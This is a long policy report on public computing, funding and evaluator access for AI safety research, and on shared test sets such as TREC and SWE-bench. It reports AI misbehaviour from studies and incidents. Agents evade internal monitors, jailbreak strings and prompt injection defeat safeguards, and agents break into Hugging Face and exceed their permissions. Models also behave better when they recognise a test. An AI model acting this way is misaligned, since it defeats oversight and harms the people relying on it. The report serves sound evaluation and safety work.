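Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in Bristol in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 class, four times the number on government machines in NAIRR's January 2026 inventory. It is the main machine in the AI Research Resource, which also includes a smaller one in Cambridge with about 1,000 Intel chips. When the government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the resource. This puts government safety testers in a better position than any team in NAIRR, but outside safety researchers get no fixed share.

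California has planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but has not built it. A state law of September 2025, SB 53, provides for a group of experts to design the cluster, which would preferably belong to the University of California. The law's stated purpose includes AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but it does not reserve any computing for safety research. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, and this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

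The European Union has much more capacity. Jupiter, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's. It belongs to a network of "AI factories", which give computing time and advice to companies and researchers. They are meant mainly for start-ups and small companies, so a university safety team is not a typical applicant.

In December 2024, Canada announced an AI computing programme of up to C$2 billion. Up to C$700 million was to encourage private data centres, up to C$1 billion was for public computing, and up to C$300 million was to help smaller companies pay for computing time. The government presented the programme mainly as a way to strengthen Canada's AI industry.

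| Programme | Capacity | Main users | Share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (United States) | 1,360 H100-class chips, shared with other users, plus older chips and donations | Researchers and educators at American institutions | No fixed share |
| AI Research Resource (Britain) | 5,448 H100-class chips in Bristol, about 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge | Academia, industry and the public sector | Priority access for the AI Security Institute |
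| CalCompute (California) | Still to be designed | Still to be decided | Safe AI is part of its purpose |
| AI factories (European Union) | About 24,000 H100-class chips at the largest site | Start-ups, small companies and researchers | No fixed share |
| Canadian programme | Up to C$2 billion for several schemes | Companies and researchers | No fixed share |

Larger programmes offer safety researchers more computing in principle, but researchers face more competition for it. A safety team gets more computing from a tenth of a small machine than from a hundredth of a machine five times the size.

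### Lockwood's case against government-built AI

Some advocates want governments to go much further than NAIRR. In September 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a group at Vanderbilt University, proposed that the American government own and run a small AI industry of its own, including data centres and models. Its safety argument was that companies have a financial reason to release models without enough testing, so public employees and independent nonprofits should be able to build and test frontier models themselves.

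Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before he moved to the AI industry, wrote an angry reply, *A critique of the call for public AI*. He thinks staffing would be the biggest obstacle. The proposal's supporters expected a public programme to attract "more affordable mission-driven staff", a claim he calls "patently absurd". The leading experts can earn far more in companies, and he doubts that a sense of mission would make up for the lower pay and the bureaucracy.

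He also doubts that the government could run the machines well enough. In his experience, commercial AI supercomputers handle breakdowns much better than those in government laboratories. He would like to see a leading government machine finish training a trillion-parameter model rather than run only a few steps. A budget dispute in Congress could also leave a building full of expensive GPUs idle for weeks.

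Lockwood argues that the models that matter most for safety will belong to companies, so researchers will need those companies' cooperation anyway. He thinks a government could not afford to compete with the largest AI companies in the world to build equivalent models of its own. He would rather build trust through partnerships, and cites the existing supercomputer programmes of NSF and the Department of Energy as successful examples.

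The Vanderbilt group had anticipated some of these objections. It agreed that the government lacks technical staff, but saw this as a reason to hire them, because a government that depends on contractors loses the ability to judge what it buys. It also thought that public AI would complement private AI, not replace it. Other supporters of public computing make arguments that don't require the government to build a frontier model. The NAIRR task force worried that limited access narrows the range of people and ideas in AI research, and *Now More Than Ever* warns against leaving resources in the hands of a few companies.

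NAIRR's size supports Lockwood's point about the cost of competing. Even with no other users, the machines in its January 2026 inventory would need more than two years at full speed to complete a run of 10^26 operations. His criticism applies much less to NAIRR itself, which roughly follows the model he recommends. Universities and national laboratories run the machines, companies contribute, and the operations centre coordinates them.

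He is less convincing about companies' motives. He says nobody he knows in the industry plans to release a superintelligent system without testing it, and that the private sector is solving the problem by itself because some workers have left to found more careful companies. But his acquaintances' good intentions are weak evidence of what companies will do under pressure from rivals, and a company founded on safety still has to compete with the others.

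The two sides differ most over how far outsiders can rely on companies' cooperation. The Vanderbilt group feared that a supplier might withhold an important service from the government, and Lockwood asked for an example of a major technology company that had done so. The three paused cloud services in NAIRR are a poor example because the companies may have given all they promised. But they do show that a safety team whose project depends on donated computing risks having to stop when the donation runs out, unless it finds another source.

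## Programmes reserved for safety research and what researchers say they lack

In national computing programmes such as NAIRR, safety researchers compete with everyone else. A few smaller schemes fund only safety work, so their records give a better idea of how many people want such support and how they use it.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The project funds research on designing AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions and on stopping systems that do. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and can cover salaries and computing. At launch, Amazon's cloud business also offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At an assumed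 price of $3 per GPU-hour, the full amount would buy about 2.2 million GPU-hours, more than twice what Voltage Park promised NAIRR.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Reviewers shortlisted 101, and the institute worked with each team to improve its plan. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60 winners, about one in 13 of the original applications. By then, new partners had raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, which has an interest in what safety research concludes. The average award was roughly £450,000.

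The winners differ greatly in how much computing they need. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to test a method of training models whose results are easier to predict, and a convincing test takes a lot of GPU time. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris need hardly any to study which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control, and whether it helps to make a system forget things. A fund that supplied only GPU-hours would have been of little use to the economists, which supports GovAI's doubt in 2022 about giving researchers compute instead of cash.

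#### What 800 applications prove

The number of applications shows that many research groups will write a short proposal on alignment when up to £1 million is on offer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked for up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget in the first stage. The institute also invited people who had never considered the subject before. Attracting good mathematicians from other fields is useful, but it means the 800 applicants were not all safety teams that had run out of money. The total is even weaker evidence of how much compute researchers lack, because a single application covered salaries, computing and all other costs.

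The shortlist is better evidence because reviewers thought its 101 proposals were worth developing. Of those, 41 received nothing. If half of the 41 were good enough to fund, the project could have used about £9 million more.

The institute could also compare the 41 unsuccessful teams with the 60 winners. But reviewers chose the winners instead of drawing lots, so the comparison would overstate the fund's effect. If output varied as much as it did among XSEDE projects, the comparison could reliably detect an increase in the number of papers only if it were at least about 80%.

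#### The missing second round

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the winners, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026, and it repeated the date in *Our priority research areas*. In *The Alignment Project*, the institute now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Its existing Challenge Fund gives up to £200,000 per project and sometimes adds computing, according to the institute's *Grants*.

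Meanwhile, several members of the team that ran the Alignment Project, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, left to found Resolution, a nonprofit that studies alignment. The departures may be unrelated to the missing round, but a specialist fund that relies on a small team is easy to interrupt.

Resolution soon received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder. This was more than four times the £27 million in the Alignment Project, the fund Resolution's founders had run. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The grant weakens the case for public money where a private funder already likes the research. It does less to help a university economist who has a good idea about alignment but doesn't want to join a new organisation, although Resolution plans to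 pass on a small part of the money to others.

#### The first results

Papers from funded projects had begun to appear by September 2026. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) studies how a weak checker can verify the work of a much stronger AI. For example, a model might read hundreds of pages of company records and report which laws the company broke. The report would depend on thousands of small judgements, and a human expert could check any one of them but would not have time to check them all.

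The method works for tasks whose final answer would stay the same even if a small share of the judgements were wrong. A false final answer then requires many false judgements, so a random sample will probably include one. If at least 10% of the judgements must be false, checking 44 at random exposes the error 99% of the time.

A deceptive model might adjust its answers to fit the checker's earlier questions. To prevent this, the checker restores the model to a saved state before each question, so the model has no memory of the others. In a small experiment with a program that recognises handwritten digits, the checker looked up about 76 judgements, while doing the largest task directly would have taken 67 million. The method fails if the model can keep notes where the checker does not reset them, as an AI agent with its own files might. Most of the work is mathematical proof, so a supercomputer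 would have added little.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that needed far more computing. Midtraining here means training a model on many documents about how it should behave, before it learns to answer users. The researchers trained open-weight models of up to 110 billion parameters to choose crews for imaginary trading ships. The documents favoured a charter of fair rules over profit, while the later training examples were consistent with either motive.

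When the two motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then changed 2% of the later examples to favour profit, and the figure fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter about as often when asked, so an evaluator who only talked to it would have missed the change.

In this project, the documents had no effect on the smallest model at any dose, so a team that could run only a model that size might have concluded that midtraining doesn't work. But more GPU-hours would not settle whether AI companies' midtraining is equally fragile. Baines and colleagues warn that their methods may differ from the companies' and ask for more openness.

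The economists' project has probably produced a paper too, since *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites work by Bergemann and others on giving AI systems reasons to be honest and obedient. None of this proves that the grants changed what researchers did. Kalai had recently co-written another paper on the same checking problem and might have written this one with other funding. The Challenge Fund asks applicants for research that would not happen without its support, but applicants have a reason to promise this even if it is untrue.

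### A free cluster for safety researchers

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, provides computing time to safety researchers. Its cluster has 80 A100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100, and a team that helps people use them. The center reports in *CAIS Compute Cluster* that the cluster has more than 150 active users and has supported about 100 papers, which have over 2,500 citations in total. It is not currently accepting new outside applicants.

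The center reserves the cluster for safety research. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote the 2022 advice that safety researchers should preferably avoid advancing general capabilities, which is hard to enforce. The supported papers include WebArena and VisualWebArena, which test how well AI agents complete tasks on realistic websites. These tests help safety researchers find out what agents might do, but they can also help developers build better agents. Another supported paper, which improves how language models represent text, is even less closely related to safety. A government that reserved compute for safety would have to decide many more such cases.

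#### What did each paper cost?

The cluster would have cost roughly $29,000 per paper, assuming it produced its 100 papers in two years, similar chips rent for $1.50 an hour, and two support engineers cost $200,000 a year each. On those assumptions, the chips cost $2.1 million (80 chips × 17,520 hours × $1.50) and the engineers $0.8 million. The cost per paper would be about $19,000 at half the rental price and about $50,000 at double. This estimate excludes the researchers' own salaries, which are probably a larger cost.

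This figure is misleading if researchers would have written many of the papers anyway, on university machines or with smaller models. The XSEDE study gives some idea of how many. If the cluster doubled its users' compute and they wrote 53% more papers as a result, as XSEDE's users did, then 53 of every 153 papers would be additional, or about 35 of the cluster's 100.

| Assumed effect of doubling compute | Additional papers out of 100 | Cost of each additional paper |
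|---|---|---|
| Every paper depended on the cluster | 100 | $29,000 |
| 96% more papers (top of the XSEDE range) | 49 | $59,000 |
| 53% more papers (XSEDE estimate) | 35 | $83,000 |
| 19% more papers (bottom of the range) | 16 | $181,000 |

A $181,000 paper could be better value than a $29,000 one if it changed how companies protect their models and nobody used the cheaper paper.

Other suppliers partly fill the gap left by the closed cluster. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits per project for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). That maximum is more than twice the $21,000 in chip time that each of the center's papers used, under the assumptions above.

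### How to inspect a large model from a laptop

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers shared access to a model that is already running, instead of allocating machines to them. A team at Northeastern University in Boston runs NDIF with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). NDIF uses computers at the University of Illinois, and NSF also lists NAIRR as a source of NDIF's computing.

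The problem it addresses is memory. According to Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, which means at least 13 chips of 80 gigabytes each before an experiment can start. On an ordinary supercomputer every team has to load its own copy and write the code that spreads it across the chips. With NDIF, an experiment works like this:

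1. The researcher writes a short program on a laptop. It names a model, a piece of text for the model to read, and the places inside the model to examine or change.
2. Free software called NNsight turns the program into a list of operations, which the authors call an intervention graph.
3. The laptop sends the list to NDIF, where the model is already loaded.
4. NDIF runs the model on the text and carries out the researcher's operations at the chosen points in the calculation.
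5. The laptop receives only the values that the researcher asked to keep.

In one example, the researcher gives a model from Meta the words "The truth is the" and raises the activity of three of its neurons, the small units that pass numbers through the model. The model then completes the sentence with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers use experiments like this to work out which parts of a model control its behaviour.

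Some jobs take a fraction of a second, so many people can use one copy of a model at once. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator, and it has a browser version for people who don't write code. This brings compute a little closer to being a public good. The chips are still limited, but one more user takes very little away from the others until the chips are busy.

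NDIF lets researchers examine the internal workings only of models whose developers have published the parameters. Government spending on more hardware would not give researchers the same access to Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

### What researchers say they lack

Surveys are the most direct way to find out whether compute limits researchers, but the best-known ones cover AI researchers in general. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at three or less out of five. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and a survey about GPUs is likely to attract people who are dissatisfied with their access to them.

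More encouragingly, the same paper reports that a language model with a billion parameters, which originally took 64 GPUs three days to train, could be trained on four GPUs in 18 days. For a model of that size, a shortage of chips delays an academic by about two weeks, and it prevents training altogether only for much larger models.

*The Main Resource Is the Human* (Musser, Gelles and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier survey of more than 400 AI researchers for CSET, the Georgetown research group. Respondents were more likely to want to spend extra money on staff than on computing. The survey predates most of the growth in AI agents, so the balance may since have shifted towards computing.

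The two surveys are compatible, because an academic can be unhappy with the computing available and still prefer to spend the next grant on hiring a colleague. A more useful survey would ask safety researchers to divide a fixed sum between computing and staff. At $3 an hour, £100,000 buys about 44,000 GPU-hours, or it might pay for a postdoctoral researcher for a year. The answers would guide a government better than a satisfaction score, because researchers would have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

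Without such a survey, the evidence on safety researchers comes from what organisations say and do. In its launch announcement, Resolution said a shortage of experienced researchers was one of the bottlenecks to spending money in the field, and admitted that its own hiring might make the shortage worse. Coefficient Giving made $52 million of Resolution's $160 million grant conditional on both hiring success and compute needs, which suggests it doubted that money alone would produce a research team.

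The models researchers choose to study may also indicate what they lack. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the inner workings of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied only models that scored below 40% on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, on which random guessing scores 25%. Open-weight models that scored much higher were available by the end of the period. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues partly blame the cost and difficulty of running large models, but they have an interest in that explanation because they built NDIF to solve that problem. Researchers may also have preferred small models because these are easier to understand.

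### Does access matter more than compute?

Some people think safety researchers need access to frontier models more than they need processors. Irving held a similar view when he worked at DeepMind. He thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a company, because companies had both the best models and the scale. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026) he calls this "a bad take". He now thinks that only some research is best done inside a company, such as full-scale training experiments and work that needs complete access to a frontier model's internals, and that company teams explore too few approaches. Irving was about to start an independent organisation when he wrote this, which gave him a reason to favour such organisations, but he has worked both inside and outside companies.

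Several useful results came from open models and small budgets. One team that used the Center for AI Safety's cluster found a way to generate strings of text that bypassed chatbots' safety training. The team developed the strings on open models, but they also worked on GPT-4, whose internals the team could not see. Another team spent a few hundred dollars retraining a Llama 2 model until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. In these cases, progress depended on someone thinking of the experiment, not on frontier access or a large computing grant.

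Other questions concern one particular model and cannot be answered by studying a different one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether frontier models would try to sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Finding that an open model behaved well would not have shown whether the closed ones did. They acknowledged that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it will not be caught. Being able to use a model is therefore not always enough, and evaluators may also need information about how the company trained it.

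#### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

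These arrangements are too new to judge by their results, but an earlier project at OpenAI suggests what they might find. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. As METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), they found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

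That is a rare case in which outside research led a developer to make a change within months. The researchers needed permission and skill, and a million GPU-hours on a public machine would not have helped. The case fits Casper and Mindermann's view that adoption is the weakest step, because people inside a company who find a fault can report it directly to those who can fix it.

| Question | What researchers need most | Example |
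|---|---|---|
| Can a weak checker verify a strong AI's work? | Theorists' time | Guan and colleagues |
| Can users remove an open model's safeguards? | A small budget and an open model | Llama 2 retraining |
| Does a training method work in larger models? | Many GPU-hours and open models | Baines and colleagues |
| How does a very large open model work inside? | A shared machine with the model loaded | NDIF |
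| Would a frontier model sabotage research? | Use of that model | Souly and colleagues |
| Does a company watch its own agents properly? | Access inside the company | METR at OpenAI |

So access matters more for checking what frontier companies do, but not for much of the rest of the field. Access also reaches fewer people. Anthropic admitted six evaluators, while the Center for AI Safety's fairly small cluster served more than 150 researchers. A company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, whereas a government controls the machines it buys.

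Access and compute also depend on each other. An evaluator who wants to retrain a frontier model needs the company's chips as well as its permission. Resolution plans no large training runs, but it expects to spend heavily on AI models that help with its research and wants the best ones. It thinks companies may refuse to share those models with outside groups that lack good security, which small nonprofits can hardly afford. A government could pay for a secure facility that many groups share. This might cost less than another supercomputer and would give companies one less reason to refuse.

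## Shared test sets: the record in earlier fields and in AI safety

A shared test set costs far less than a supercomputer, and the American government has paid for such test sets since the 1980s. Its contests in speech recognition and text search are the closest precedents for public test sets in AI safety. The government supplied the data and the scoring, and researchers chose their own methods.

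The contests followed the common task method. An organiser fixes a scoring rule and publishes examples with correct answers, such as speech recordings with transcripts. Teams use these examples to build their systems. A neutral body then scores every system on a second, hidden set, because a system can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them.

Modern AI test sets developed from this method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts: a problem to solve, a dataset split in two, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. But many of today's test sets are entirely public, and developers often run the tests on their own models.

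### Speech recognition

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared speech recognition research to schemes for extracting gold from the sea, and American funding for it largely stopped. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, returned to the subject in the mid-1980s with a small budget and wanted to see what results its money produced. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, credit a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, with the idea of a scored competition. The linguist Mark Liberman, who used to work at Bell Labs, gives more of the credit to Charles Wayne, who organised the first competition in 1987.

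Only two systems took part. Carnegie Mellon University's relied on rules written by experts. The other, from the company BBN, was a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won clearly. The score was crude, since it counted correct words regardless of their importance, but it settled an argument that years of debate had not. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, think no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time.

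Liberman drew several lessons from the contests that followed. Error rates tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year until they reach a limit that depends on the task and the quality of the data. If a system gets 40% of words wrong and the rate falls by a fifth each year, it gets 13% wrong after five years. Most of the progress comes from many small improvements, and researchers find uses for the shared data that nobody had planned.

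The contests may not have caused this steady decline, because computers were getting faster and digital recordings more plentiful in the same years. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s and needed both. But the contests clearly showed which approach was worth the extra computing power.

### What TREC was worth

In 1992 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual contest for search systems. Researchers had been testing search systems on collections of about 12,000 documents, too few to show how a system would perform on a real archive. The first TREC offered about 750,000. NIST also supplied the queries and organised the judging of which documents were relevant to each.

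TREC is unusual among shared test sets because economists have estimated its value. NIST commissioned the study, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), from the research institute RTI International. RTI asked people who worked on search systems to put a dollar value on what TREC had given them, a method economists call contingent valuation. The study compared this with a hypothetical world in which no public agency had supported TREC and researchers had to manage without it.

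The study received 404 responses and based its estimates on the 93 from the United States. The 28 respondents from companies worked for firms that together accounted for 58% of American corporate spending on search research.

| 1991 to 2009, in 2009 dollars | Respondents' organisations only | Scaled up to the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $105 million | $153 million |
| Costs, including users' costs | $30 million | $30 million |
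| Benefit per dollar, after discounting | $3.35 | $5.07 |

Discounting, here at 7% a year, gives less weight to later years because money is worth more sooner than later. It lowers the ratio slightly because the costs began before the benefits.

The valuation is the weak point. Respondents were pricing something they had received free, and people who answer a survey about TREC probably like it more than people who don't answer. There was also no comparison group of researchers without TREC. But even if respondents overstated the value threefold, the lower estimate would still slightly exceed the costs.

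The estimate also leaves out the time saved by people who use search engines. Respondents thought that web search met people's needs much faster in 2009 than in 1999, and attributed 32% of the improvement to TREC. On that basis, TREC saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours. This figure is less reliable than the others, because hardly anyone could know what share of Google's progress came from a government contest.

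What researchers did with the data is better evidence of its usefulness. Of the 93 American respondents, 91 had used a TREC test collection, 70 had published papers using one, and 44 had used one for a task that TREC never set. In a presentation, NIST likewise describes the programme as a relatively small public investment that reached far more people than took part in the contest.

TREC cost NIST and its partners about $1.5 million a year. Through 2009, they had spent less than a tenth of the cost of caBIG, the failed cancer data network. NIST also avoided caBIG's main mistake by not trying to build a search engine. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving the field but told the researchers that it had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies. A public safety test could fall behind AI companies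 much faster.

### Does a shared score speed up a field or narrow it?

The statistician David Donoho makes the most ambitious case for the method. He observed that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the method systematically, including machine translation and fingerprint recognition. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he attributes AI's rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", which combines shared data, shared code and open challenges. A researcher can download a rival's program, change one part, and see from the score whether the change helped. Donoho expects any field that adopts these practices to progress faster.

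His evidence has the same problem as other studies of successes. Fields where answers are easy to score, such as speech transcription, are the most likely to adopt the method, and they may also be the easiest for machine learning. If so, the method gets credit for progress that came from the nature of the task. AI safety would be a severe test of his theory because its results are hard to check.

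Koch and Peterson agree that the method worked but blame it for what they call an "epistemic monoculture". A single score rewards accuracy, but not using less data and electricity or being easier to explain. They argue that this favoured deep learning, which improves reliably with more data and compute, over methods that were easier to understand. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticisms, repeats their warning that researchers who need a record score to publish will refine proven methods instead of trying new ones. A record score may also be weak evidence that a method is better. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites studies in which the best method depended on the choice of test set, or in which chance variation between training runs was larger than the reported improvement.

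The criticism matters for safety because interpretability researchers want to be able to explain models. But Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that shared tests don't always narrow a field. From the late 1980s until about 2011, machine learning researchers used shared tests while decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks all competed. Journals also valued other evidence, such as graphs of how much data a method needed. The field narrowed after companies found that they could raise scores just by adding data and compute.

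A shared score therefore seems most likely to narrow a field's research when teams can raise their scores by spending more money. A government could reduce this risk by publishing several safety scores instead of one official ranking, much as TREC divided its contest into separate tracks. It could also keep funding work that doesn't raise any test score.

### What public bodies supply in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's most widely useful contribution may be Inspect, a free open-source program for testing AI models that it released in May 2024. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets how the model works on them (for example, whether it can use a web browser), and a "scorer" that marks the result. A researcher can run the same test on models from different companies by changing one setting. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains dozens of published tests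 in this format.

Inspect looks more like TREC than caBIG, because people outside the institute chose to use it. METR, for example, moved to Inspect from its own testing software. Inspect makes tests easier to repeat, but it does not fix flaws in the tests themselves.

The institute also runs its own tests on frontier models, often before release, and keeps many of the tasks private. According to the trade publication Forkast, the institute found in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could carry out supply-chain attacks in a simulation. The model wrote malicious code, invented fake identities and slipped the code into shared software. Governments and developers learn from these tests, but university researchers can't use the private tasks.

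In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does similar work. In January 2025 the institute examined AgentDojo, a public test set that hides malicious instructions in the emails and files an AI agent reads. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time against one version of Anthropic's Claude. New attacks by the institute's testers raised the success rate to 81%. The public test had made the agent look far safer than it was. The institute published its improvements so that others could use them.

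The European Union relies more on law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and lets the European Commission's AI Office run evaluations itself. TREC's organisers had no such power, since entering a search engine was voluntary. In 2025 the AI Office sought outside contractors for its evaluation work, with a budget of about €9 million.

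MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium whose members include Google and Microsoft, built a shared safety test without a government. The test, AILuminate, launched in December 2024 and has about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Half are for practice and half stay hidden. The test grades chatbots from "poor" to "excellent", and the top grade requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers. This design is close to the original common task method. Companies that want to reassure customers have a reason to pay for it, but less reason to pay for a test of whether their models would deceive people. MLCommons also depends on members whose products it grades.

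### Contamination

The clearest case of contamination comes from software engineering. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults and requests from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and passes if its solution satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI produced this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same.

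OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for contamination in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds per task. Each of the three reproduced the original solution or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. The tasks come from public software projects, so the solutions were probably in the training data even if the test set was not.

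A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test where it has seen 40% of the items, and it answers all of those correctly. If the seen and unseen items are equally hard, then:

score on unseen items = (0.90 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 83%

A rival model that has seen none of the items and scores 86% is then better, although the leaderboard ranks it lower. The correction depends heavily on the share of items seen. With the same total score, the corrected score is 87.5% if the model has seen a fifth of the items and 75% if it has seen three-fifths. OpenAI showed that models had seen some SWE-bench tasks but did not estimate the share, so nobody can correct the published scores this way.

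Many of the tasks were also faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59%. One task rejected any solution that lacked a function with a particular name, but the task description never mentioned that name. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full set. If a model that has not seen the solutions fails all of them, it cannot score above about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Contamination and faulty tasks also make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original solution can supply the missing name.

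OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests people trust, but its own model was among those exposed to the answers. The independent research group Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommends protecting test sets with passwords, adding marker text that lets developers filter them out of training data, and writing new tasks in private. Marker text works only if developers look for it. Private tasks offer better protection but cost more. A public body could help just by paying engineers to check existing tests. Having six engineers each spend an hour on every one of 500 tasks would cost $300,000 at $100 an hour.

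### Saturation

A test set is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. On a 500-item test, the difference between 98% and 99% is five questions, which could easily be luck. Tests now reach this point quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking.

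OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after its audit estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks were too strict and others too lenient, so a high score might reflect bad marking as well as better models.

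Saturation is more dangerous in safety than in programming, because a perfect score can lead people to conclude that the problem is solved. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test requests. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials to get an upper limit with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million such requests would lead to about 3,000 harmful answers. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and the test requests would have to resemble what users really ask.

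Harder tests need to be ready before the old ones stop being useful. In AI safety, making a test harder often means using a stronger attacker rather than harder questions, as the American work on AgentDojo showed. A government that takes a year to agree a contract for each test can't replace them in time if they stay useful for only eight months.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its testers it suspected a test and would prefer them to be honest about it. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that looks for deception in AI models, has since found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's responses at a high reasoning setting, according to Forkast.

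The effect of test recognition can be calculated much like that of contamination. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of situations it takes to be real, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41% of tests at random, testers will see it misbehave in 5.9% of them, which is a moderate error. But recognition is unlikely to be random. The situations most likely to lead to misbehaviour, such as an unguarded password next to an impossible task, may also look the most artificial. If the model recognised every test in which it would otherwise misbehave, testers would see no misbehaviour.

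Awareness doesn't always change behaviour, so 41.1% is not the share of results that are wrong. The figure could also understate awareness. OpenAI tracks what it calls verbalized metagaming, where a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, but testers can't count such reasoning when the model doesn't write it down.

One result for GPT-6 Astra shows how hard such tests are to interpret. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The new model may be much safer, or it may be better at noticing that it is being tested. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),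 a report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings and should be considered together with the findings on test awareness.

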